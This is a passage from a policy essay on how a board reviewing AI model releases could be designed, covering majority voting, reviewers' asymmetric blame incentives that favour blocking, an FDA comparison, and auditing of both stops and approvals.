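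Nine independent members who vote by majority are less likely than one reviewer to stop a good decision or allow a bad one. No real board would do this well, since its members would share a staff report and influence each other in discussion. But a board can get some of the benefit if its members each examine different parts of the evidence and write down a provisional view before they talk.

### Reviewers who only get blamed for disasters

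If a reviewer approves a model that causes a catastrophe, everyone will know who approved it, but the people who would have benefited from a safe model she blocked may never know what they missed. Suppose releasing a model would bring a gain of $4 billion and carry a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 million, so society should want the release. A reviewer who expects blame for a disaster but none for wrongly blocking a model is still better off blocking it.

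There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect would be for AI. The FDA has tended to be stricter than its advisers, at least at first, which fits the theory because the agency takes most of the blame for a dangerous drug. But the FDA may also have known more or applied its legal standard more carefully.

Thomas lists excessive regulation and capture by the industry as the main criticisms of a body like the one he proposes. The same body could have both problems. It could be too strict about a famous model that newspapers are covering and too lenient about an internal deployment that only the company knows about.

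The body's charter can require members to consider the benefits of a release as well as the dangers. Members could also record their risk estimates so that auditors can later check whether they treated similar cases alike. Each year the auditors would re-examine samples of both stops and approvals.

Mistaken stops are harder to identify, because nobody sees what the model would have done. The auditors could look for clues in a later restricted release or in a competitor's similar model. If that model had the same abilities and weaker safeguards, and caused no serious harm in a year of wide use, the stop might have been a mistake. But a year without serious harm proves little about a 1 percent risk, so the auditors should also check whether the members' reasons were sound when they voted.
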